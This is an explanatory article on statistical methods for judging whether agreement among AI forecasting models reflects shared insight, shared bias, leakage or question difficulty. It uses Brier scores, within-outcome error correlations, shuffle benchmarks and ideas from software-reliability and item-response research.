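# Separating shared insight from shared bias when AI evaluators agree on resolved forecasting questions

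## What agreement on a resolved question can show

In AI forecasting, a large language model estimates the probability, such as 80%, that an event will happen by a certain date, and the outcome is later known. Researchers often put the same questions to a panel of several models. In an early test, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions and could not statistically distinguish its accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites this result as the closest precedent for its own work.

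Panel members tend to agree. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested frontier models on questions from a 2025 tournament and found their forecasts highly correlated. Five models that all answer 90% look more convincing than one, sometimes with good reason. They may all have picked up something true, made the same mistake, or answered a question that nobody could get wrong. Agreement looks the same in each case, so telling the cases apart requires waiting for outcomes and comparing the forecasts with them.

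### Questions, probabilities and scores

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a yes/no forecast as the probability that a question resolves yes, given only the information available before the forecast date. The question must have a resolution rule and a resolution date. Metaculus, a site where people post forecasts and build track records, tells question writers to use only tangible facts. It calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers one about the country's score in a named report.

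In an invented example, the question is whether the Tarrow Bridge will reopen to road traffic by 30 June. On 1 June, five models give probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.90. The median human forecast that day is 0.70. The bridge reopens on 24 June, so the question resolves yes, which counts as 1 (a no would be 0).

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The panel's mean of 0.90 scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, and the crowd's median of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the bridge stayed shut, the panel would have scored 0.81 and the crowd 0.49. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens (*ForecastBench*, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950)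 introduced the score for rain forecasts, but added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its numbers are twice as large as the modern ones.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster says 80% on a hundred occasions and the event happens on about eighty of them, the forecasts at that level are well calibrated. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated without ever distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

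A panel agrees when the spread among its forecasts is small, and log-odds measure that spread better than probabilities do. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about 4.6 at 99%. Forecasts of 50% and 52% are 0.08 apart on this scale, while forecasts of 97% and 99% are 1.1 apart. The second gap should be larger because a 97% forecast leaves three times as much chance of failure as a 99% forecast.

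The usual baseline is a human forecast, which may come from a site's community median, a prediction market's price, or a group of superforecasters, people with a consistently strong record in forecasting tournaments. Humans used to be much more accurate than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports Brier scores on 568 resolved Metaculus questions of 0.084 for the community and 0.161 to 0.183 for three older models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, but the institute was extrapolating from superforecaster predictions last collected in 2024.

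### Four reasons for a panel to agree

Suppose all anyone has is the Tarrow Bridge forecasts and the outcome. At least four different stories fit them.

The question may have been easy. Perhaps the county had already opened three of the four lanes by 1 June and had only to paint the last one. Any sensible forecaster would then have said 90% or more, and the models' agreement would reflect the question more than the models. A human median of 0.70 would be odd if the question were that easy, which is one reason to collect human forecasts. To keep easy questions from inflating its results, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer among only the items that both get wrong. This measure still includes hard questions, which can make unrelated forecasters fail together, so question difficulty needs a separate control.

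The models may have read the same valid evidence. An engineer reported in late May that the bridge had passed its final load test. All five models found the report, but few of the human forecasters did. In this case, the panel's forecast was 20 percentage points higher than the crowd's because of a real fact about the bridge.

The models may share an error. The transport ministry issued a press release promising a June reopening, and all five models relied on that date, although the ministry's dates usually slip. The bridge happened to open on time. Spiro's data may contain a similar error, since all three models overstated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. He names overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes and leaves separating them to later work.

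Models can also share an error without agreeing closely. If events of some type happen 40% of the time and three models give them probabilities of 55%, 70% and 85%, the models disagree widely, but all three estimates are too high. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* defines diversity as weakly correlated errors and explicitly distinguishes it from spread among the estimates.

Or the models may have seen the answer. If someone runs the test in September, the training data or the search results may include a news story about the reopening. This is called leakage, and it can produce confident, unanimous and correct answers without any forecasting.

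### Why one outcome settles so little

An event correctly forecast at 80% still fails to happen one time in five. When it doesn't happen, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though nothing was wrong with it. A bad forecast can also score well by chance, as happened with the ministry's press release.

A single resolved question is weak evidence. Suppose that either the panel was right to say 90% for the Tarrow Bridge or the crowd was right to say 70%. A yes is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.3 times as likely if the panel was right, so someone who began with even odds should raise the probability that the panel was right only to about 56%. A no would have been stronger evidence, lowering that probability to 25%, but it still would not have been conclusive.

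Many questions of the same kind provide better evidence than one. If the panel says 90% and the crowd says 70% on each of a hundred unrelated questions, about 90 should resolve yes if the panel is right and about 70 if the crowd is right, and chance will rarely hide a difference that large. With only ten questions it easily can, because events with a true probability of 70% produce nine or more yeses about 15% of the time. So we can judge whether the panel showed insight only over a set of forecasts, not on the Tarrow Bridge alone.

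### Shared insight and shared bias

The shared departure is the panel's mean forecast minus the crowd baseline on the same question. For the Tarrow Bridge, it is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20. Over many questions, a shared departure counts as shared insight if it carries information about the outcomes that the baseline lacks. In that case, among questions with the same crowd forecast, those with higher panel forecasts resolve yes more often than those with lower ones. The departure counts as shared bias if it carries no such information or shifts forecasts away from the outcomes.

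Imagine 200 questions, each of which the crowd gives a probability of 0.60. The panel's mean forecast is 0.75 on half of them and 0.45 on the other half. In every row below, 120 of the 200 resolve yes, so the crowd is well calibrated and its Brier score is 0.240.

| What the departure carries | Yeses among the 100 with the panel at 0.75 | Yeses among the 100 with the panel at 0.45 | Panel's Brier score |
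|---|---|---|---|
| Insight, correctly sized | 75 | 45 | 0.2175 |
| Insight, exaggerated | 65 | 55 | 0.2475 |
| Bias, no information | 60 | 60 | 0.2625 |
| Bias, pointing away | 50 | 70 | 0.2925 |

In the exaggerated case, the panel scores worse than the crowd, but its departures from the crowd's forecast still sort the questions correctly. They are three times too large. A forecast a third of the way from the crowd's to the panel's would have a Brier score of 0.2375, better than either. Comparing Brier scores alone would miss this, so a later test regresses the outcome on both the crowd's forecast and the departure.

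A panel that sits a constant 10 points above the crowd on every question can improve on the crowd's score if the crowd is too low overall. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, better than the 0.44 for one who always gave the climatological 20%. Brier thought the first forecaster deserved credit, and he was right. But the shift does not help distinguish wet days from dry ones, so it corrects the baseline's calibration and does not count as shared insight in the sense above.

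Both definitions depend on the baseline. The Tarrow panel departs by +0.40 from a flat 50%, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives as the chance level for yes/no questions, but by −0.03 from a market price of 0.93. Measured against 50%, even a panel that merely copied the human median would seem very insightful. The choice of baseline also affects real results. A forum post, *The copier line*, examined 423,396 resolved forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions and found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Many of those entries would presumably score well against a 50% baseline.

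Comparing a panel with a human baseline can also miss bias, because any error the crowd and the panel share cancels out of the difference between them. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters leaned too high or too low on similar topics to the models (a correlation of 0.87). With only five topics and a p-value of 0.053, this evidence is weak, but it is enough to make a small difference from the crowd poor proof that a panel is unbiased.

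### What resolution adds to human labels

Some of the most detailed work on correlated errors studies a related task, in which language models grade text and researchers compare the grades with human ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten language models judge which of two responses was better. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.206. By a standard formula, ten such judges are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. The 3.5 estimate measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Three frontier judges from different companies were more accurate, but their errors were more strongly correlated, at 0.56, and the experiment did not identify the cause.

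In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for judges that might make different errors when grading texts against a rubric, or list of criteria. Ordinary LLM judges reason in words before giving a verdict, while a "decision model" returns only a probability for each permitted answer. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges on material from seven public benchmarks. On all seven test sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

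For the sharpest test, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of those seven sets and checked how the three LLM judges had answered the same items. Of 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition would occur anyway, since judges that all grade slightly too low will often give the same low grade. To estimate how much, the study counted how often each LLM judge gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. The expected share was 50.3%. For the Decider, the observed share was 86.5% and the expected share 47.9%, although the observed share was no higher than expected on one set, of learners' essays.

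So the errors are correlated across two different kinds of judge, though some of them may not be errors. Each human label on the graded scales was the raters' average, rounded to a whole level, and on the essays 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider graded the essays almost half a level below the human labels when halves were rounded up, but this shortfall vanished when they were rounded down. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The human raters also worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the AI judges read rewritten rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch list overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions, shared training, reluctance to give top marks and rater disagreement as possible contributors, but write that "our data cannot tell them apart".

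A resolved forecasting question rules out some of these explanations for agreement. Whether a bridge is open doesn't depend on a rater's taste or rounding rule, and the forecasters can read the resolution rule in the question. A few questions still resolve ambiguously, and Spiro dropped those. The forecasters may still share training or misread the question in the same way, so an outcome can reveal a shared mistake without explaining it. Outcomes also add their own noise. Although a second rater can regrade an essay, nobody can repeat June to see how often the bridge would open.

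Even so, scoring against outcomes can favor a forecast that departs from the crowd's, while scoring by agreement with the crowd always penalizes it. The version of ForecastBench that Karger and colleagues described in 2025 scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. With the crowd still at 0.70, the Tarrow panel's 0.90 would have earned a penalty of 0.04, and a copy of the crowd's number would have earned none. Scored against the outcome after the bridge opened, the panel's penalty would have been 0.01 and the copy's 0.09.

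## Why raw error correlation misleads, and what holding the outcome fixed does

An obvious test for shared mistakes in a panel of models is whether their errors rise and fall together across many questions. A model's signed error is its forecast minus the outcome, p − y, and the raw error correlation between two models is the correlation of their signed errors across all the questions. Two models with nothing in common can have a raw error correlation near 1, so a high value doesn't by itself show that they keep making the same mistakes.

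The Tarrow Bridge opened, so the five models' errors ran from −0.12 to −0.08. A sixth model that picked 0.30 at random would have had an error of −0.70. If the bridge had stayed shut, all six errors would have been positive. Any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. This alone makes any two models' errors tend to move together from one question to the next.

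### The outcome sits in both errors

Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own means, and correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. For two models' signed errors, the covariance expands to

Cov(p₁ − y, p₂ − y) = Var(y) − Cov(p₁, y) − Cov(p₂, y) + Cov(p₁, p₂)

The first term, the variance of the outcomes, does not depend on the models. If a share s of the questions resolves yes, this variance is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when half of them do. The two subtracted terms grow with skill, because a skilled model gives higher forecasts to questions that resolve yes. Only the last term involves both models' forecasts.

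Suppose that half of the questions resolve yes and that two models each answer 0.3 or 0.7 at random, with equal probability. Their forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes and to each other, so the last three terms are zero and the covariance is 0.25. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, so each model's error variance is 0.25 from the outcome plus 0.2² = 0.04 from the noise. The raw error correlation is 0.25/0.29 ≈ 0.86.

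Less noise makes the raw error correlation more misleading. It is 0.25/0.26 ≈ 0.96 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and exactly 1 when both models always answer 0.5.

The same thing happens with forecasts of amounts. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, treat experts' forecasts as independent draws and note that the errors can still be correlated. In their setting, adding experts lowers the squared error of the average forecast toward the variance of the outcome, not toward zero.

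In *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026), forecasts varied far less than outcomes. Ramdowar examined 928 roughly three-month returns on shares, crypto assets and other investments that seven AI "advisors" on his company's platform had forecast. Half of the advisors' average forecasts were within 3.16 percentage points of zero, while the actual returns ranged from −52% to +206%. When two forecasters both stay that close to zero, each error is mostly the return with its sign reversed, so their errors will nearly match however they reached their forecasts.

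Squaring the errors first doesn't reliably help. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* correlates the squared errors of 15 models across 94 questions to measure how redundant each model is. For the two coin tossers above, the squared errors happen to be uncorrelated. But if 20% of questions resolve yes and two uninformed models each answer 0.1 or 0.3 at random, both have large squared errors on every yes and small ones on every no, so their squared errors have a correlation of 0.90.

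### Splitting the questions by outcome

Computing the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no fixes this problem. Within each group, y is constant, so every covariance term that contains it is zero and only Cov(p₁, p₂) remains. The correlation of the errors then equals the correlation of the forecasts. For the coin tossers, this within-outcome correlation is zero, as it should be.

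Correlating forecasts across all questions at once also keeps y out of the formula, but has the opposite problem. Two skilled models both give higher forecasts to questions that resolve yes, so skill by itself makes their forecasts correlate. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in 104 football matches. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943, and averaging all seven models' forecasts improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Some of this overlap would presumably appear between any two forecasters who can tell a strong team from a weak one.

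A hypothetical pair of good models shows how much error correlation skill alone can produce. Half of the questions resolve yes. Each model assigns a probability of 0.8 to half of the questions and 0.2 to the rest. Both are calibrated, so 80% of the questions at 0.8 resolve yes. The models use separate evidence, and their forecasts are independent among questions with the same outcome. Each has a Brier score of 0.16.

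On questions that resolve yes, each model's mean forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its mean error is −0.32. On questions that resolve no, its mean error is +0.32. Only the outcome links the models, so their error covariance is 0.32² ≈ 0.102, and dividing by the error variance of 0.16 gives a raw error correlation of 0.64. Their forecasts have a correlation of 0.36 across all questions and zero within each outcome.

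The error correlation of 0.64 also equals the Brier score divided by the variance of the outcomes, 0.16/0.25. This formula holds for any two equally accurate, calibrated forecasters who have only the outcome in common, and is useful for checking published figures.

### The "single oracle" result

In the first study of *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions. The questions had resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, and at least 20 people had forecast each one. Every model received the same short prompt, which contained the question's title and background and asked only for a probability. Spiro set the models to answer with almost no randomness. He then computed each model's signed errors and correlated them between each pair of models.

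The raw error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, with an average of 0.77 (p < 0.001 for each pair). Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one. This is worrying because the models were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community.

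The p-values don't help much, because they test whether the correlation differs from zero, and even two forecasters who answered by tossing coins would easily pass that test. A better benchmark is the raw correlation that equally accurate models would have if they shared only the outcome, but a Brier score doesn't determine it. The calibrated pair above had a Brier score of 0.16, about the same as Claude's, and a raw correlation of 0.64. Two models that answer only 0 or 1, each wrong on its own random 16% of questions, would also have Brier scores of 0.16, but their raw correlation would be only 0.16.

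The benchmark also depends on the share of questions that resolve yes. If that share is 30% instead of half, the variance of the outcomes falls to 0.21, and a calibrated pair with Brier scores of 0.16 has a benchmark of 0.16/0.21 ≈ 0.76. Two models with nothing in common except the outcome would then nearly match Spiro's 0.77. His models weren't calibrated, so this is not an estimate of his true benchmark. But he reports neither the share of yeses nor any within-outcome correlation, so readers can't tell from his paper how much of the 0.77 comes from the models. The paper also has a placeholder where the address of its data should be, which makes this harder to check.

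The models probably shared something beyond the outcome. They had the same prompt and much of the same training text, and the football forecasts correlated at 0.943, far above the 0.36 that the calibrated pair reached through skill alone. But Spiro's figure doesn't establish how much they shared.

Raw error correlation can still be used to estimate how much averaging would help. If three models have equal error variances and a raw error correlation of 0.77 between each pair, the error variance of their average is (1 + 2 × 0.77)/3 ≈ 85% of a single model's, so averaging them would improve accuracy only a little. This calculation should include the outcome's contribution to the errors, because averaging can't remove it.

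Averaging is not the best way to combine these forecasts, however. When both models in the calibrated pair say 0.8, the average is still 0.8. But the models have separate evidence, and each forecast multiplies the odds of yes by four, so from even odds the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. Combining the forecasts this way gives a Brier score of 0.118, compared with 0.131 for the average and 0.160 for either model alone. Using one model's forecast twice would leave the score at 0.160. So a second model can improve the forecast substantially even when the raw error correlation is 0.64.

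Real panels also contain models that are more useful than would be possible with a single oracle. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a formula that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models tended to give more to those whose squared errors were less correlated with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48). A model's own accuracy rank was almost unrelated to its weight (−0.08). Error correlation can therefore help in choosing models to combine, even when it exaggerates how alike they are.

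Raw error correlation also misses the most obvious shared bias in Spiro's data, the models' tendency to overstate the probability of yes. Correlation subtracts each model's mean error, so this shared overstatement contributes nothing to the 0.77. Lowering every GPT-4o forecast by 12 points would have removed the model's average bias without changing its correlations with Claude and Gemini.

### Are people really more independent?

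Spiro writes that error correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3 and that the models' figure is about three to five times higher, though by his numbers the ratio could be from 2.6 to 7.7. This would be strong evidence that the models are unusually alike if people and models had answered the same questions and he had treated their errors the same way.

But for the human range he cites a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, *The wisdom of select crowds*, rather than computing it from Metaculus forecasts. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article about that research from Duke's Fuqua business school, the paper used professional economists' forecasts of inflation, national output, unemployment and other indicators. These forecasts are amounts, not probabilities of a yes. The outcome still enters both errors, but its share of the total depends on how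 predictable the indicator is and how much the economists differ, so there's no reason to expect the same benchmark.

The shortcut from the calibrated pair gives a rough estimate of the raw error correlation between people on yes/no questions. Suppose two people are each as accurate as the whole Metaculus community, with a Brier score of 0.084, which few individuals would manage. If they are calibrated and share nothing but the outcome, and half of the questions resolve yes, their raw error correlation is 0.084/0.25 ≈ 0.34. That is already above the range Spiro gives for humans, and less accurate people would have a higher correlation. A fair comparison needs individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions, with within-outcome correlations for both people and models.

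### Redundant models can be unbiased

A high within-outcome correlation doesn't prove bias either. Suppose two calibrated models read the same opinion poll before each of many elections, and both forecast a 0.8 chance that the candidate wins when the poll favors the candidate and 0.2 when it doesn't. Among the elections the candidate won, the forecasts still vary, because the poll favored the opponent in a fifth of them. The two models' forecasts always match, so their within-outcome correlation is 1, even though neither model is biased.

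The second model still adds nothing for anyone who has the first, since two forecasts of 0.8 based on the same poll justify 0.8, not 0.94. The within-outcome correlation measures this redundancy. If both models added 15 points to every forecast, they would be badly biased, but the correlation would still be 1.

| Invented pair, with half of questions resolving yes | Brier score of each model | Raw error correlation | Within-outcome correlation |
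|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tossers answering 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Calibrated, separate evidence | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Answers of 0 or 1 only, separate mistakes | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Calibrated, same poll | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Same poll, every forecast 0.15 too high | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |

### Why calibration needs both outcomes

Calibration can't be checked separately within each outcome group, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts look biased there. In the poll example, events that each model puts at 80% happen 80% of the time. But each model's mean forecast is 0.68 among the questions that resolved yes, where the outcome is always 1, so it seems to have underestimated these events by 32 points. Among the questions that resolved no, it seems to have overestimated by the same amount.

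Someone who studied only the surprises would make a worse mistake, taking calibrated forecasts for a shared blind spot. In a fifth of the elections that the candidate won, both models had said 0.2. When a calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event happens one time in five.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters have an incentive to predict disaster every time. It cites the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the lack of a warning, and Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

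They also simulated 10,000 outcomes drawn from a bell curve. One forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome and reported it honestly. An "extremist" knew the same thing but always added 2.5, which is two and a half standard deviations of the outcomes. Across all the cases, the honest forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with the honest forecaster's 1.35.

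With yes/no questions, an extreme forecaster can look accurate even more easily. A model that answers 0.99 to every question has a Brier score of 0.0001 on the questions that resolved yes, while the calibrated models score 0.16. But on all the questions together, it scores 0.49.

The solution is to group the questions by forecast, whatever their outcome. For example, we can count how many of the questions on which a model said about 80% resolved yes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) derives this for supermarket sales. An item that sold nothing on a given day always looks overforecast, because any sensible forecast of average sales is above zero. Averaging the sales of all items with the same forecast avoids the problem.

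Lerch and colleagues advise against any grouping by outcome, which a within-outcome correlation requires. Their main objection doesn't apply to it, because it only compares the models' forecasts with each other and doesn't test whether a mean forecast of 0.68 is too low. For the same reason, it can't show whether either model was right.

### A benchmark that keeps each model's accuracy

Other studies of AI agreement have also had to separate it from accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This works for multiple-choice tests, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so every pair of models would score 100%.

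*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) instead estimates how often two models would agree by chance, given their accuracies. If both are right on 80% of yes/no questions and make unrelated mistakes, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, their agreement exceeds chance by half of the maximum possible amount, since (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The paper's measure, CAPA, replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability the model gives to the correct answer.

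A simulation can do the same for probability forecasts while keeping more detail about each model. It separates the questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. Within each group, it shuffles each model's forecasts among the questions, independently of the other model's. It then recomputes the raw error correlation. Repeating these shuffles several thousand times gives the range of raw error correlations to expect from models that are independent given the outcome.

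Shuffling moves each model's forecasts only among questions with the same outcome, so its Brier score, average bias and calibration stay exactly the same. Simulating new models with the right Brier score would not be enough, because the calibrated pair and the pair that answered only 0 or 1 had equal Brier scores but benchmarks of 0.64 and 0.16, respectively.

Suppose that two models forecast 400 questions, of which 200 resolve yes, and that each model gives only calibrated forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2. Shuffling one model's forecasts among questions with the same outcome will give a raw error correlation between 0.60 and 0.68 about 95% of the time. If the raw correlation before shuffling is 0.77, as in Spiro's study, the models share more than the outcome. But their within-outcome correlation is only 0.36, which hardly suggests a single oracle. For two models that answer only 0 or 1, the same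 raw correlation would mean a within-outcome correlation of 0.73.

The shuffle treats all questions with the same outcome as interchangeable, but some yeses were obvious weeks ahead and others surprised everyone. Two models with entirely separate evidence will both give higher forecasts to the obvious ones, and shuffling destroys that pattern. An observed correlation above the simulated range could therefore come from shared evidence, shared error, or just a mix of easy and hard questions.

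## Holding question difficulty fixed

Even among questions with the same outcome, two models' forecasts may be correlated only because some questions were harder than others. To tell whether they share evidence or errors, we have to compare them on questions of similar difficulty.

### Why unrelated failures coincide

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. One proposed safeguard was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million.

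Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation is too optimistic. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on x. Two programs drawn separately from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, they fail together at the average of θ(x)², and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

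P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + Var(θ)

Suppose that half of a set of forecasting questions are easy and half are hard, and that every model lands on the wrong side of 50% on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. If two models' errors are independent within each group, both models fail on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. Squaring the average failure rate of 30%, which ignores difficulty, gives only 9%. The four-point difference is the variance of the failure rate across questions, 0.2² = 0.04. As a result, when one model is wrong, the other is wrong 43% of the time instead of 30%.

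Failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input, however low the average failure rate is. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented cases, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input makes more than 10% of programs fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Assuming independence, five versions would seem enough to bring the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but it takes seventeen.

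Varying difficulty also limits how accurate a vote among forecasters can be. With the easy and hard questions above, a majority of three models is wrong 26.4% of the time, compared with 21.6% if their errors were independent. Adding more models makes the vote nearly perfect on the easy questions, but the vote is still wrong half the time on the hard ones, so its overall failure rate never falls below 25%.

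The same arithmetic applies to probabilities. Suppose half the questions that resolved yes were obvious, with forecasts averaging 0.8, and half were surprising, with forecasts averaging 0.4. On each question, each model's forecast is independently 0.1 above or below that average, at random. Two models' forecasts are then uncorrelated within each half, but across all the questions that resolved yes, their correlation is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.

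*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) shows how much agreement question difficulty alone might explain. Its three models decided how prediction-market questions had resolved, rather than forecasting them, and each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time, but one voting system improved on a single model by only about one percentage point. The lowest correlation between two models' errors was 0.53, for GPT-4o and Llama.

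Differences in question difficulty alone could produce that correlation, even though it looks like strong evidence of shared mistakes. If each model failed 61% of the time on the hardest 29% of the questions and never failed on the rest, two models whose failures were independent on any given question would have an average failure rate of 18% and an error correlation of about 0.53. The real questions may not divide so neatly, but the correlation can't rule out this explanation.

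Difficulty is also harder to interpret in forecasting than in software. A program that fails on an input has a fault, but even a well-judged forecast lands on the wrong side of 50% when an unlikely event happens. A high failure rate on a forecasting question can therefore come from bad luck as well as from a hard problem.

### When methods differ, and when people share misconceptions

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, where different teams can use different methods. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the result in a short formula. If methods A and B have failure rates θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), then

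P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose that models with web search are wrong on 10% of questions about current events and 50% of questions about long-run statistics, and that models with a good statistical database but no search have the opposite pattern. Two models of different kinds will both be wrong on only 5% of the questions, compared with 9% if their errors were independent and 13% for two models of the same kind. A single difficulty score for each question would not capture this, because every question is easy for one kind of model and hard for the other.

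Popov and Littlewood warn that the quantities in these formulas are hard to estimate, and call Eckhardt and Lee's model "essentially a conceptual one". Few projects can afford dozens of versions of the same program. Estimation is easier in forecasting because many models can answer the same question cheaply.

In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

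But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. The students' shared classrooms don't explain the difference, because in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence with great confidence, but their test assumed that each program was equally likely to fail on every test case. The excess joint failures could come from some cases being harder or from programmers sharing misconceptions. Knight and Leveson examined the programs and found that four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is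 180 degrees.

Eckhardt and Lee's model does not distinguish difficult cases from shared misconceptions. Since θ(x) is the share of programs that fail on x, any mistake that is common among programmers makes x "difficult" by definition. This is harmless when estimating how often a vote will fail, but it is a serious problem when testing whether a panel of AI models is biased, because the answer depends on whose failures define difficulty.

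### Local independence between forecasters

Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, separates a question's difficulty from a person's ability by modeling the probability of a correct answer as a function of both. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)) for a person with ability a and a question with difficulty b. A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

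The theory assumes local independence, meaning that answers are unrelated once ability and difficulty are fixed. In 1984, the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a statistic called Q3 to check this. It subtracts the predicted probability of a correct answer from the actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and correlates these residuals. Yen correlated pairs of questions across people to find questions that depend on each other. For a panel of AI models, the correlation is instead between pairs of models across questions.

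Because the residuals give more weight to surprising failures, two models that miss the same easy question provide much more evidence of a link than two that miss the same hard one. If two models each had a 73% chance of being right and both are wrong, both residuals are −0.73 and their product is 0.53. If each had only a 27% chance, both residuals are −0.27 and the product is 0.07.

An analyst can control for difficulty without first converting probability forecasts to right or wrong answers. Among the questions that resolved yes, the analyst predicts each model's log-odds from the question's difficulty and the model's usual log-odds, then correlates the residuals between models. The analyst repeats this separately for the questions that resolved no. The results depend heavily on how difficulty is measured.

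### Choosing a measure of difficulty

The most obvious measure of a question's difficulty is how badly other AI models did on it. ForecastBench uses a version of this measure to compare entrants that answered different sets of questions. It estimates an effect for each forecaster and each question, then subtracts the question's effect from the Brier score. An entrant that scored 0.20 on questions where most others scored 0.25 can then rank above one that scored 0.15 on questions where most others scored 0.12.

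The human crowd's forecast provides a second measure of difficulty. If the crowd is calibrated, its expected Brier score at a forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. A comparison among questions with the same outcome should group them by the forecast itself rather than by this expected score, because a yes resolution is much more surprising at 10% than at 90%.

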